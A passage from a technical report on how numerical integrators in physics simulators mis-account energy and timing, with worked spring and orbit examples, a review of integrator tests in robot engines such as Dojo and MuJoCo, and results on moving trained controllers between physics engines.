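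Researchers have tried to avoid the Ge–Marsden result by varying the step size. Kane, Marsden and Ortiz popularised methods that choose each step size to conserve energy. *Adaptive Hamiltonian Variational Integrators and Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2017) explains that such methods are symplectic only in an extended sense that treats time as another coordinate. *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?* argues that they don't avoid the result, because a variable-step method of this kind becomes a fixed-step method in the extended space, where the same result applies. These methods also take a lot of computation because they have to solve for the position and the step size together at every step.

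### How much a fixed energy determines

The spring example makes energy conservation look more powerful than it is. The spring's state is just two numbers, so fixing the energy restricts it to a single closed curve. If an integrator conserves the energy, its only possible error is in when the block reaches each point on that curve.

A system with n degrees of freedom needs 2n numbers to describe its state, and fixing the energy removes only one dimension, leaving a surface of dimension 2n − 1. A robot with 20 joints and a torso that can move and turn freely has 26 degrees of freedom and a state of 52 numbers, so fixing its energy leaves 51 dimensions. If the robot floats in empty space, conservation of linear and angular momentum removes six more, but on the ground most of those momenta can change.

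States with the same energy can be very different. A 10-kilogram torso moving at 1 metre per second has 5 joules of kinetic energy, and so does a 100-gram hand moving at 10 metres per second. An integrator that wrongly moved all the energy from the torso to the hand would pass an energy check, and an optimizer could exploit that error to earn more reward in a throwing task.

Symplectic integrators constrain more than the motion's energy. Some systems, called integrable, have as many independent conserved quantities as degrees of freedom, and Sanz-Serna reports that symplectic methods keep all these quantities close to their true values for long times. Position errors then grow at most linearly with time, whereas with conventional methods they typically grow quadratically. But a robot with many coupled joints is unlikely to be integrable, and if its motion is chaotic, small errors can quickly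 change which of the allowed states it reaches.

If their conditions hold, the theorems rule out a steady energy gain by an isolated system under smooth forces. An optimizer searching the simulator then can't find a perpetual-motion machine that runs on integration error, however it arranges the masses and springs. The designer still has to cap the stiffness, because a search that can push ωh past 2 by stiffening a spring will do so. The theorems would not have covered Sims's swimmers even with such a cap, because their muscles did work on them throughout the run.

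## Why the promise weakens when an agent pushes and switches

The theorem for symplectic integrators describes isolated bodies, but an optimizer usually trains bodies that push. A walking robot's energy should change at every stride, so the test that still applies is the power balance. Over one step it reads

E' − E = W − D + error,

where W is the work done by motors or muscles and D is the modelled dissipation.

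A symplectic integrator can fail this test in either direction, and the worked examples below show by how much. The calculations are original to this report and use only the update rules already given for the spring, so a reader can check each line.

### One push and three ways to move the mass

Hold a force F constant for one step on a free mass m moving at velocity v. The new velocity is v' = v + hF/m, which is exactly right for a constant force. The kinetic energy therefore rises by

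m(v'² − v²)/2 = hFv + h²F²/(2m).

The work is F times the distance moved, which depends on the integrator. Explicit Euler moves the mass at the old velocity v, so the distance is hv and the work is hFv. The kinetic energy rises by h²F²/(2m) more than this work. Because F is squared, a pull produces the same surplus as an equally strong push.

Semi-implicit Euler moves the mass with the new velocity. The distance is hv + h²F/m and the work is hFv + h²F²/m, so the same amount of energy, h²F²/(2m), is lost. If the program instead uses the average of the old and new velocities, the distance is hv + h²F/(2m) and the work exactly equals the change in kinetic energy. Störmer–Verlet also moves the mass this way when the force is constant.

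For example, with a force of 10 newtons, a limb segment of 100 grams and a step of 1/30 second, the error is 0.56 joules per step. Suppose the segment starts at rest and its joint lets it travel a ninth of a metre (about 11 centimetres).

| How the position advances | Error per step | Steps to cover 11 cm | Energy on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old velocity (explicit Euler) | +0.56 J | 2 | 2.22 J |
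| New velocity (semi-implicit Euler) | −0.56 J | 1 | 0.56 J |
| Average velocity (exact here) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.11 J |

Under explicit Euler, the segment arrives with twice the energy the muscle could have given it over that distance. For a given force, a segment ten times lighter gets ten times the surplus. This is why twitching light parts could help a simulated creature, as it did Sims's swimmers, although the force and mass here are illustrative, not his. Shortening the step h helps only gradually, because the error per step falls with h² but there are more steps, so the error per second falls in proportion to h.

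The surplus can appear without any change in speed. When a muscle pushes a free mass for one step and pulls it equally hard for the next, explicit Euler correctly returns the mass to its original velocity. But the work done on the mass, force times distance, totals −h²F²/m over the two steps, so on paper the muscle has gained h²F²/m of energy and the mass has lost none. A creature benefits when something in its body depends on distance, such as a spring-like tendon or a joint with limited travel. On the free spring, this error in the work accounts for half of the energy growth under explicit Euler, averaged over a swing. The other half comes from the spring's potential energy, which rises by h²kp²/2 more than the work done on the spring.

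### How missing energy can hide an unstable controller

The loss under semi-implicit Euler looks harmless because it can't propel anything. For someone checking a controller, it may be the more dangerous error.

Digital controllers typically hold a motor's force constant between measurements. Suppose a controller measures the position q of a mass m every h seconds and applies the force −kq until the next measurement, so that the motor imitates a spring. Because the force is slightly out of date, the motor adds energy to the oscillation, and without enough friction the real machine will shake harder and harder. In the exact solution, with ω² = k/m, the energy grows by an average factor of 1 + (ωh)²/2 from one measurement to the next. At ωh = 0.1, that is 0.5% per measurement, or 65% over 100 measurements.

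If this controller is simulated using semi-implicit Euler with one step per control period, the update is identical to that of the free spring, so the energy stays within its 5% band forever. The integrator removes, on average, exactly the energy that the motor adds. A safety check on this simulation would pass an unstable controller because the integrator keeps the energy bounded. With five steps per control period, semi-implicit Euler shows four-fifths of the true growth. Explicit Euler with one step per period shows twice the true growth.

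Haptics engineers, who build devices that let people feel virtual objects, have a condition for preventing the same effect. *Passivity Analysis of Discrete-time Counterparts of the Bilateral Controlled Teleoperation Systems* (2020) gives the condition for a virtual wall as b > KT/2 + B, where b is the physical damping of the device in the user's hand, K and B are the wall's stiffness and damping, and T is the controller's sampling period in seconds. A wall that meets this condition is passive, meaning it can't give out more energy than it has received. If the wall has no damping, the threshold is KT/2, exactly the damping needed to cancel the growth in the example above.

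### Switching a spring for profit

An agent can also do work by changing the body's stiffness, without pushing anything. Many robots use impedance control, in which the motors imitate a spring with programmable stiffness. Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* that stiffening a deflected spring increases its stored energy, and something has to supply the added energy. For a spring stretched or compressed by q, raising the stiffness from k₁ to k₂ takes (k₂ − k₁)q²/2 of work.

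Suppose the agent raises the spring's stiffness from k₁ to k₂ when the block is at distance d from the rest position and moving toward it, then lowers it back to k₁ when the block is at distance d on the other side and moving away. The first switch adds (k₂ − k₁)d²/2 of energy and the second removes the same amount, so in the real system a pass leaves the energy unchanged.

For unit mass, semi-implicit Euler's modified energy is M = p²/2 + kq²/2 − (h/2)kpq, which depends on the stiffness. Raising k from k₁ to k₂ changes it by

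(k₂ − k₁)q²/2 − (h/2)(k₂ − k₁)pq.

The left-hand term is the agent's real work. The other is error, and its sign depends on the direction of motion. On the way in, pq is negative, so M rises by (h/2)(k₂ − k₁)|pq| more than the work. On the way out, pq is positive and the spring softens, so M falls by the same amount less than the work the agent gets back. If |pq| is equal at the two switches, the simulated system gains

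h(k₂ − k₁)|pq|

on every pass, and the agent has done no net work.

Because M is conserved, the block gains speed hk₂d as it crosses the middle and loses speed hk₁d as it travels out and back. Each pass therefore raises its speed at the switching point by h(k₂ − k₁)d, which agrees with the energy gain up to a term in h². For example, with k₁ = 1, k₂ = 2, h = 0.1, a starting amplitude of 1 and switches at d = 0.71, the energy grows by about 10% on the first pass. After ten passes, or five full swings, the speed at the switching point has doubled and the energy is 2.5 times its starting value.

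These figures assume that a computed state falls exactly at the switching distance each time. The steps will usually miss that distance, and missing it by one whole step changes the work of switching by about as much as the gain. That change is real work, however, and a log of the power balance would separate it from the error.

Each step in this run is still symplectic, but the theorem doesn't apply because the forces no longer come from one fixed energy function. With the opposite timing, the agent would lose energy. If the program updates the position first, the last term of M changes sign, and the timing that gains energy is reversed. An optimizer can find the right timing without any information about the integrator, since it keeps whichever timing scores better.

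### The same gain from the step size

The last term of M contains the product of the step size h and the stiffness k, so changing h shifts M in much the same way as changing k. Suppose the program switches from h₁ to a longer step h₂ on the way in and back to h₁ on the way out. The gain per pass is k(h₂ − h₁)|pq|, and here the switches do no real work. This gain caused the 5% growth per half-swing seen earlier with steps of 0.1 and 0.05. If the step size depends on how the body moves, an agent can control the gain by controlling the motion.

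Astronomers have met the same problem when computing long, accurate orbits. In *Variable Timestep Integrators for Long-Term Orbital Integrations*, Lee, Duncan and Levison warn that naively varying the step destroys the desirable properties of symplectic methods. In an orbital simulation in *Decreasing Computing Time with Symplectic Correctors in Adaptive Timestepping Routines* (2010), halving the step after 10,000 years substantially reduced the energy error, but from then on the modified energy described a different system.

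Richardson and Finn (2011), in *Symplectic integrators with adaptive time steps*, worked out when changes in step size feed energy into a spring. They varied the step size regularly and found an instability when it rose and fell at close to twice the spring's own frequency. A rule that shortens the step whenever the spring is far from its rest position varies the step size at that rate, because the spring reaches full deflection twice per cycle. In one run, the step size varied by 40% either way, and a circle of starting states stretched into a long thin ellipse with the same area. Some of the states had spiralled far outwards, even though the integrator had preserved the phase-space geometry throughout.

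A known remedy treats time as an additional coordinate. The designer chooses a rule for how the step size depends on the state, and the integrator takes equal steps in an artificial time. *Adaptive Variational Integrators* (Schmitt and Leok, 2017) shows how to build variational integrators this way. The transformed equations contain an additional force that depends on the slope of the step-size rule. Semi-implicit Euler lacks this force when a program simply changes h. The rule must be positive and depend only on the state of the body, so a program that also adjusts h in response to the agent's commands would need a different method.

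A second-order method makes these gains much smaller. Störmer–Verlet's modified energy for the spring is

E − h²k²q²/8,

with no pq term. The switching trick then earns exactly nothing if the agent stiffens and softens at the same distance. At unequal distances the simulated energy changes by the agent's real work times 1 − h²(k₁ + k₂)/4, so at the values used above the simulator undercounts the work by 0.75%. With only two stiffnesses this still gives no free energy, because the error is proportional to the net work and vanishes with it. With three, it can. Suppose the agent switches from stiffness 1 to 3 at distance a, from 3 to 2 at b, and from 2 to 1 at c. If 2a² = b² + c², the net work is zero and the system gains h²(b² − c²)/8.

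An agent can also gain a little energy by varying Störmer–Verlet's step size. If it causes steps of 0.1 while the block moves outwards and 0.05 while it returns, it gains about 0.19% per half-swing for k = 1, so the energy takes about 185 swings to double, compared with seven for the semi-implicit example. Richardson and Finn found the same scaling in their instability, where the range of unstable frequencies shrinks in proportion to h for the first-order method and to h² for the second-order one. The gain is therefore small for a typical run, but it can accumulate whenever the agent controls the timing.

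### Shadow work

Molecular simulations face the same accounting problem for a different reason. Researchers use the work done on a molecule to estimate its physical properties, so any work the integrator does biases the estimate. Sivak, Chodera and Crooks (2013), in *Using Nonequilibrium Fluctuation Theorems to Understand and Correct Errors*, use "shadow work" to mean the energy that a finite-step integrator itself adds or removes. They studied Langevin dynamics, which adds friction and random kicks to the ordinary forces on particles to represent the surrounding heat.

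They picture each deterministic step as having three stages. The simulator changes the system's energy function to the modified one, moves the particles while conserving the modified energy, and then changes the energy function back. The two changes do work on the system, just as stiffening a spring would. To measure this work, a program doesn't need a formula for the modified energy. It only has to compute the true energy before and after the deterministic moves. The energy change over a full step is then

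ΔE = heat + protocol work + shadow work,

where protocol work comes from deliberate changes, such as dragging a particle or stiffening a spring. In the switching example there is no heat, the protocol work cancels over a pass, and the shadow work adds up to h(k₂ − k₁)|pq|.

Sivak and colleagues tested the idea on boxes of 220 to 3,520 simulated water molecules. Even with nothing driving the water, shadow work kept entering the system and leaving as heat, which held the system away from equilibrium. They measured the distance from equilibrium as a free energy, which is also the most work a device attached to the water could extract. For 220 molecules with flexible bonds, at a typical step of one femtosecond, this free energy was 11.4 times the thermal energy k_BT. With rigid bonds, the water reached this level only at about five femtoseconds, well beyond the usual two. The free energy grew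 roughly as the fourth power of the step size, so halving the step would cut it about sixteenfold.

In their other test, they dragged a particle in a steep-sided well at constant speed, with 100 million runs for each estimate. The correct free-energy change was zero. Estimating it from protocol work alone gave an error that grew roughly with h², and including the shadow work removed that error. They also describe a correction during the run, in which the program accepts each step with probability min(1, exp(−W/k_BT)), where W is the shadow work, and reverses the velocities when it rejects one. This restores the right equilibrium statistics but can make the simulation explore more slowly.

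These corrections rely on random forces at a known temperature, and a typical robot simulator has neither. Recording shadow work should carry over more easily. A designer could record it in each episode and reject controllers that depend on it. The record has to be detailed, because a gain in one joint can cancel a loss in another. It also has to separate the effects of the agent's actions from those of the integrator. Sivak, Chodera and Crooks (2013), in *Time Step Rescaling Recovers Continuous-Time Dynamical Properties for Discrete-Time Langevin Integration*, do this by making each deliberate change in its own substep, with the positions held fixed. The protocol work is then the potential energy after the change minus the potential energy before it.

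### Integrators that satisfy the power balance

The obvious reply to both worked examples is that numerical analysts can build integrators that pass the test. Celledoni and Høiseth (2017), in *Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, do this for models that list every port through which energy can enter or leave. Each port has an input u, such as a force, and a matching output y, such as the velocity of the point where the force acts. Their product is power. Without friction, the integrator satisfies

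H(x') − H(x) = h·y·u

at every step, where H is the energy, x and x' are the old and new states, and y is the output that the integrator calculates for the step.

The construction replaces the slope of the energy function with a discrete gradient, a vector g chosen so that g·(x' − x) equals H(x') − H(x) exactly. The update has an internal part, which only moves energy within the system, and an input part. Taking the dot product of g with the update cancels the internal part, so the energy change is exactly h·y·u. This works for any smooth energy function and any step size for which the equations have a solution. For the pushed mass, it gives the rule that uses the average of the old and new velocities.

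The implicit midpoint rule also satisfies the balance, but in general only when the energy is quadratic in the state. *Structure-Preserving Time Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems via Discrete Gradient Pairs* (Schulze, 2023) compares the two approaches on a simplified flow model with non-quadratic energy and reports a comparatively large error in the midpoint rule's balance. *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations* (Kinon, Morandin and Schulze, 2025) extends the exact balance to jointed bodies, including friction and the constraints that hold the joints together. Like other implicit methods, this one has to solve a system of equations at every step.

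These integrators require the actuator model to supply a single input value per step, which Kinon and colleagues take at some point within the step or as an average over it. The program must calculate the work from the output that matches this input. If it instead multiplies the motor's force by the velocity at the start of the step, the energy account will show an error that the integrator did not introduce.

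The guarantee also requires every change an agent can make to go through a port. It assumes a fixed energy function, and an agent that changes the spring's stiffness k between steps changes that function without using a port. One solution is to treat k as part of the state, with its rate of change as the input and q²/2 as the output, where q is the spring's displacement. The energy added by stiffening the spring then counts as energy supplied by the agent. But the energy kq²/2 is no longer quadratic once k can vary, so the midpoint rule isn't enough to preserve the guarantee if the stiffness changes during a step.

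The model must also reproduce the controller's timing. Celledoni and Høiseth let the input depend on the output for the same step, which depends on the state at the end of that step. They also show that the combined energy stays constant when an actuator is modelled as a second energy-storing system connected through the ports. If the controller that imitates a spring were modelled this way, the simulated oscillation would never grow, while the real one gains 0.5% per period. To show the instability, the model must hold the force calculated from the last measurement. The power balance will then correctly count the growth as work done by the motor.

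Finally, the energy balance records the agent's work but doesn't limit it. A motor with unlimited power can still throw a robot across the room in a simulation that accounts for energy perfectly, so the designer has to specify a maximum force, a maximum power or a finite battery. Mühlbauer and colleagues impose such a limit on robots that share control with a person. Their controller compares the power needed to stiffen a spring with the power that damping is absorbing at that moment. When the damping power is too low, one of their methods scales down the spring's effective deflection so that, for a fixed target, only the person can add energy. They note that abrupt changes in stiffness make this rule hard to run on a controller that works in discrete time steps.

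Schulze points out that his theorem covers only the power balance, not how closely the simulated motion follows the true one, which he tested numerically. In his example, the new method's error shrank with the step size at the same rate as the midpoint rule's, even though only the new method satisfied the balance exactly.

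## Numerical experiments with bounded energy and wrong trajectories

Most published tests of structure-preserving integrators for robots plot the energy but not the error in the path, so they would not detect a wrong path with the right energy. These integrators do very well on energy, although several of the tests compare them with weak methods.

### Tests that favour conservation

Brüdigam and Manchester tracked the energy of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) for 60 simulated minutes in 10-millisecond steps. The energy stayed constant under their first-order variational integrator, but the energy error grew substantially under Heun's method, an explicit second-order Runge–Kutta method.

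Heun's method is a weak baseline for such a long run. A double pendulum with metre-long links swings at roughly ω = 5 radians per second. For a spring with that frequency, Heun's method would raise the energy by about 75% over the 360,000 steps of this test. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method would lower it by less than 0.01%, although it evaluates the force four times per step instead of twice. In a ten-second training episode, however, Heun's method would add only 0.16%, which few optimizers could turn into a visible advantage.

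*Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates* (Brüdigam, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with Heun's method and added a test with friction, using a metre-long pendulum with a damped joint and steps of 0.1 seconds. The variational integrator reproduced the energy loss well after a small initial error, while Euler's method drastically underestimated the damping.

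For a uniform rod with the pendulum's mass, length and damping, friction should remove about 14% of the energy per step during small swings, averaged over a swing. Explicit Euler adds almost as much energy as friction removes, so the net loss is only 0.3% per step, and an optimizer would in effect be working with a frictionless joint. Semi-implicit Euler with the same friction would remove 15% per step, so this simple change of integrator would fix most of the error.

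Both teams also tested whether closed loops of links stay closed. The baselines enforced the joints only through accelerations, so gaps could form. If a small error leaves two links separating at a millimetre per second, keeping their relative acceleration at zero lets them continue separating at that speed. The variational simulators did not drift this way because they enforce the joint positions directly. But the baselines also lacked stabilisation, a common remedy that pulls separated links back together like a damped spring. The tests therefore show the value of enforcing positions more than that of variational integration.

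*A Linear-Time Variational Integrator for Multibody Systems* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2016) compared a variational integrator with semi-implicit Euler, a baseline that looks much stronger, by simulating a hanging chain of ten bodies with one-millisecond steps. Only semi-implicit Euler dissipated energy, even though it keeps a spring's energy bounded.

The likely reason is that the program applied semi-implicit Euler to joint angles and joint velocities. In those coordinates the inertia depends on the pose, and the method is no longer symplectic. An engine's crank turning a piston, with no gravity or friction, shows the effect. Let I be the crank's effective inertia at angle q, s the slope of I at that angle, and v the angular velocity. The method computes

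v' = v − hsv²/(2I), then q' = q + hv'.

The energy is E = Iv²/2. Expanding its change in powers of h and adding the changes over one full turn gives, to leading order, a loss of

(h/4)(2E)^(3/2) ∫ s²/I^(5/2) dq.

This expression can't be negative, so the crank loses energy whichever way it turns. If the inertia varies as a cosine by 50% either side of its mean and a turn takes about 63 steps, the crank loses about 5% of its energy per turn. The spring's bounded energy therefore doesn't carry over to every robot simulator that offers semi-implicit Euler. Such a loss can hide an unstable controller, as with the digitally controlled spring.

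*Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) presents a robot physics engine of the same name that uses a variational integrator. The team compared it with MuJoCo by simulating an "astronaut", a humanoid floating without gravity, contact, joint limits or damping. After random forces had moved its joints for one second, they tracked its energy for 100 seconds, using time steps from 0.001 to 0.1 seconds. Dojo's energy oscillated within a small band that narrowed as the steps got shorter, and Dojo conserved linear and angular momentum to machine precision. MuJoCo's energy and momentum drifted in every case.

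This is good evidence about passive motion over a useful range of step sizes. However, Howell and colleagues don't specify which of MuJoCo's integrators they used. They also measured the energy only after the joint forces had stopped, so the test provides little evidence about whether either engine would correctly account for the work done by a robot that keeps applying joint forces.

Howell and colleagues also dropped a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a floor. In MuJoCo, its feet sank 28 millimetres into the floor with steps of 0.01 seconds and 46 millimetres with steps of 0.001 seconds, and the simulation failed with steps of 0.1 seconds. In Dojo, the feet stayed above the floor at all three step sizes. Because MuJoCo's error was larger with the shorter step, its soft contact model is a more likely cause than its integrator. In a similar test by Brüdigam and colleagues, a falling cube sank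 2.7 centimetres into MuJoCo's floor under the default settings. Howell and colleagues traced a sideways drift of sliding boxes to another modelling choice, a simplified friction law, and the drift also appeared in Dojo when they used that law.

A variational integrator can still behave badly at some step sizes. Brüdigam and colleagues simulated a linkage whose bars repeatedly line up, which causes trouble for constraint solvers. With steps of 0.01 seconds, their method kept the energy error bounded, but another variational method accumulated energy error and followed an increasingly wrong path. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the two methods gave almost the same results. In this case, the faulty trajectory would have shown up in an energy log.

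### The right energy at the wrong time

A spring shows how a trajectory can go wrong without such a warning. Semi-implicit Euler moves the block by hp' in one step, after moving it by hp in the step before. Since p' = p − hkq and ω² = k, three successive positions q₋, q and q₊ satisfy

q₊ − 2q + q₋ = −(ωh)²q.

Störmer–Verlet gives the same relation. Now suppose the simulated block oscillates at some frequency ω', so that its position after n steps is cos(nω'h). The positions just before and after any step add up to 2cos(ω'h) times the position at that step. Substituting this into the relation gives 2cos(ω'h) − 2 = −(ωh)², which simplifies to

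sin(ω'h/2) = ωh/2.

For small steps, the simulated frequency is too high by a fraction of about (ωh)²/24. At ωh = 0.5, or about 12.6 steps per cycle, it is 1.07% too high. After about 47 cycles the simulated block is half a cycle ahead, so it is at one end of its swing when the real block is at the other.

The table compares three integrators on this spring at ωh = 0.5, after the real block has completed 47 cycles.

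| Integrator | Simulated frequency | Energy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Störmer–Verlet | 1.07% too high | Within 7% of the true value | Half a cycle early |
| Implicit midpoint | 2.0% too low | Exact | 0.94 of a cycle late |
| Classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 0.05% too low | 12% lost | 0.02 of a cycle late |

The midpoint rule has no energy error, yet its timing is the worst of the three. The Runge–Kutta method has by far the most accurate timing, despite having the largest energy error. Part of its timing advantage comes from evaluating the force four times per step. With the same number of evaluations, Störmer–Verlet could take steps a quarter as long and would be only 0.03 of a cycle early, with an energy error below 0.4%. Störmer–Verlet is therefore still a good choice for the same number of force evaluations, but its energy error doesn't show whether the step is short enough for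 accurate timing.

An optimizer can exploit the shifted frequency. Suppose it must make the block swing as far as possible using a weak force that rises and falls at a fixed frequency. The best choice is the block's resonant frequency, because each push then arrives in step with the motion. In a Störmer–Verlet simulation at ωh = 0.5, the resonant frequency is 1.07% above the real one, so the optimizer will choose a frequency that is too high. With an open-loop plan, which fixes the pushes in advance without measuring the block, the simulated swing grows with every cycle.

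The real swing also grows at first, but the pushes gradually drift out of phase with it, and after about 47 cycles they begin to remove energy. By then the real swing is about 60% as large as the simulated one. After about 93 cycles the real block is almost at rest, while the simulated swing has doubled since cycle 47. The midpoint rule would cause the same failure in about half the time. Its power balance is exact, so all the energy in the simulated block would come from work done by the force, and checking the energy balance would not reveal the error.

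The loss depends on friction. With a damping ratio of 0.2%, typical of something that rings for a long time, the real swing is about 18% of what the same force could produce at the true resonance. With a ratio of 5%, the resonance is so broad that the real swing reaches 98%. A controller that measures the block's motion and pushes in the same direction would avoid the problem, because its timing follows the real oscillation.

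Changing the step size is a more useful check here than monitoring the energy. At half the step, the simulated resonance is only 0.26% too high, and the swing built by the tuned push stops growing after about 62 cycles, so a designer who reran the plan this way would see it fail before building anything. The relevant frequency may belong to a small part of the machine. With 10-millisecond steps, ωh = 0.5 corresponds to a vibration of 8 cycles per second, which could be the flexing of a long arm whose main motion is much slower.

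### Why shorter steps gain little time in a chaotic system

The spring's timing error grows in proportion to time, so a shorter step can keep it small for as long as a task needs. In a chaotic system, a small error δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ measures how quickly neighbouring motions separate. Double pendulums can behave this way, and so can real ones released from almost the same position. If a plan can tolerate an error Δ, the simulated path is useful for a time

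T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because this time depends on the logarithm of the error, reducing the error by a given factor adds a fixed number of seconds. Suppose λ is 1 per second, the initial error is one micrometre and the largest acceptable error is one centimetre. The prediction then stays acceptable for 9.2 seconds. With a second-order integrator, steps ten times shorter make the error about 100 times smaller, which adds 4.6 seconds. Shortening the steps tenfold again takes another ten times as much computation and adds another 4.6 seconds.

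Halving the step squares the time covered by the energy theorem but adds only 1.4 seconds to the time for which this path is accurate. Rounding also limits that time, because double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits. Even with a perfect integrator, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ metres would grow to a centimetre in about 32 seconds.

Each extra digit of precision extends that limit by the same amount of time. In *Numerical verification of the microscopic time reversibility of Newton's equations of motion*, Portegies Zwart and Boekholt (2018) used about 40 digits for the positions of three bodies attracting one another. They ran the system forward for 100 units of time and then back, and the bodies returned to their starting positions to better than one part in a trillion. Such precision can keep a computed path accurate, but it doesn't help a robot whose sensors measure the starting position only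 to a tenth of a millimetre.

Chaos also makes search misleading. Suppose an optimizer tries 1,000 open-loop plans for throwing a many-jointed chain at a target, and the plans are equally good except for chaotic differences in where the chain lands. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Even if the simulation represents the whole range of outcomes correctly, the winning plan would get a typical score on the real machine, because the starting position is never exactly the same. To find out whether a plan is better, the designer has to repeat it from many slightly different starting positions and average the scores.

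### Artificial chaos in simulated orbits

Long steps can also make a regular system look chaotic. Astronomers have studied this closely because they use symplectic integrators to simulate planetary orbits over billions of years. The most famous of these, the Wisdom–Holman method, moves each planet along an exact ellipse around the Sun and adds the pull of the other planets as a brief kick at each step.

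In *Dynamical Chaos in the Wisdom-Holman Integrator*, Rauch and Holman tested the integrator on a particle orbiting a fixed centre while a weak, constant force pulls it in one direction. This problem has an exact solution with regular motion. With a typical setting of the force, the simulated particle's energy error wandered like a random walk until the particle escaped to infinity. This happened with both 100 and 1,000 steps per orbit.

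The kicks arrive at regular intervals, so they can resonate with the orbit when a whole number of steps takes as long as a whole number of orbits. A long, thin orbit has many such resonances because the particle passes the centre in a small fraction of each orbit. When the resonances are wide enough to overlap, the simulated motion becomes chaotic. Rauch and Holman found islands of stability at step sizes that matched a single resonance, and with a much weaker force the energy error stayed bounded for about a billion orbits. A run can therefore look reliable because its step size happens to fall on an island, which a run with a slightly different step size would reveal.

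The energy theorem excludes close approaches to a point mass, so the typical failure does not contradict it. The failure shows that a fixed step lasting a tiny fraction of the orbital period can still be too long for the fastest part of the orbit. An optimizer designing a spacecraft's route could find this error by accident, because an orbit that passes close to a planet might gain enough spurious energy to escape without fuel.

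Hernandez, Zeebe and Hadden (2021), in *Stepsize errors in the N-body problem*, looked for the same fault in simulations of the real Solar System. They focused on Mercury, whose orbit may become unstable over billions of years. Their criterion uses the planet's speed at pericentre, its closest point to the Sun. If Mercury kept circling at the angular speed it has there, one full turn would take

τ = 2π √[(1 − e)³a³ / ((1 + e)GM)],

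where e is the eccentricity (how elongated the orbit is), a is half the ellipse's length, M is the Sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The step should be no longer than about τ/16. For Mercury this limit is 3.6 days at an eccentricity of 0.2, but only 1.3 days at 0.55 and about 8 hours at 0.8. A step that works today can become too long as the orbit changes.

Hernandez and colleagues compared three large sets of published simulations, which began with steps of 4, about 8.1 and about 9.1 days. The method with 9.1-day steps divides each step into shorter ones, so its effective step is about 5.3 days. The set with 4-day steps also has a shorter effective step. The set with 8.1-day steps therefore has the longest effective step, and it also gave the highest probability of Mercury becoming unstable. After about 3.5 billion years, its probabilities were inconsistent with those of the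 other two sets, which agreed within their error bars.

This ranking fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the three sets also treated relativity, tides and Pluto differently. Their controlled tests are stronger evidence. In a system of the Sun and two planets, several symplectic methods began to fail at about the same step size, close to the τ/16 limit. The higher-order methods had smaller errors at short steps but couldn't take clearly longer steps before failing. They are more accurate only when the step is already short enough to follow a planet around the Sun.

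Energy checks can miss errors in the trajectory. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) describes a symplectic simulation in which Mercury's orbit suddenly shrinks about 340,000 years into one part of the run, then quickly becomes unstable. An error-controlled integrator, which shortened its steps when Mercury passed close to the Sun or another planet, kept the size of the orbit essentially stable. The paper concludes that a relative energy error below about 10⁻⁸ is not enough to show that the symplectic steps were accurate.

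*Fast and reliable symplectic integration for planetary system N-body problems* (2015) gives a simpler example. In an artificial test problem, the widely used software package MERCURY wrongly predicts that two bodies orbiting each other will fly apart, although its errors in total energy and angular momentum are small. An error that is small compared with the total energy can be large compared with the energy that holds one pair together. Similarly, an error too small to notice in a robot's total energy can greatly affect how its fingers move.

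Statistics can remain accurate after individual paths have become unreliable. According to Hernandez and colleagues, earlier work on two-planet systems obtained accurate statistics when the step met the pericentre criterion. Simulated test particles had the wrong distribution of orbits once the step was too long to follow pericentre. A correct distribution is enough to estimate how often Mercury's orbit becomes unstable, but not to ensure that the real system will repeat the one run an optimizer selects out of thousands.

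### Moving plans and policies between simulators

Running the same optimizer under different integrators would test how much the integrator matters to the optimizer. Howell and colleagues came close to this comparison when they ran iterative LQR, a planning algorithm that repeatedly improves a sequence of control forces, in both Dojo and MuJoCo.

The planner slid a box one metre to the right in both engines, reaching a final cost of 14.5 after 30 iterations in Dojo and 13.5 after 95 in MuJoCo. It lifted the box one metre in Dojo but failed to do so in MuJoCo. For a hopping robot, the final cost was 8.9 in Dojo and 26.7 in MuJoCo, though the two robot models and cost functions were not identical.

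We can't tell from these results which integrator is harder to exploit. Dojo used longer steps, a hard contact model and exact gradients (how much each control force changes the result), while MuJoCo used soft contacts and estimated its gradients by repeated simulation. The lower objective value for sliding the box in MuJoCo might come from an error, a different contact model or a better plan. Replaying each plan in the other engine could have helped separate these explanations.

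The remaining experiments show that Dojo is useful, but they don't test whether optimizers exploit simulation error. Howell and colleagues trained simple running controllers for two standard simulated robots. Training with Dojo's gradients needed 5 to 10 times fewer samples than random search to reach similar rewards. They also fitted the shape and friction of a simulated box to recordings of a real box thrown onto a table, and recovered the real box's dimensions to within 5%. They leave open whether controllers trained in Dojo transfer better to real robots.

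Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, moved trained controllers between physics engines. They trained policies (rules for choosing an action from the current observation) on the same nominal task in different engines. They ran training 100 times, with different random seeds, for each combination of task, engine and learning algorithm.

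Many policies failed when moved to another simulator, even on simple tasks. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, policies trained in the Bullet engine with the PPO algorithm averaged 195 points in Bullet, but only 26 in OpenAI Gym's hand-written version of the task and 13 in the ODE engine. Policies trained in ODE averaged 118 points in Gym. On a similar pendulum task with the TD3 algorithm, policies trained in MuJoCo scored 199 in MuJoCo and 112 in Bullet, while those trained in Bullet scored 182 in Bullet and only 2 in MuJoCo.

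A large drop shows that a policy depends on something specific to the engine it was trained in, but not necessarily on an error. The engines differed in much more than their integrators, and even the observations did not always match. For the four-legged Ant robot, most of the observation variables in the Bullet version were dummies, so a policy trained there had never learned to use the information that MuJoCo supplied. Some MuJoCo-trained Ant policies scored higher in Bullet than in MuJoCo, 448 against 138, which suggests that the two tasks differed in difficulty or in how behaviour was scored.

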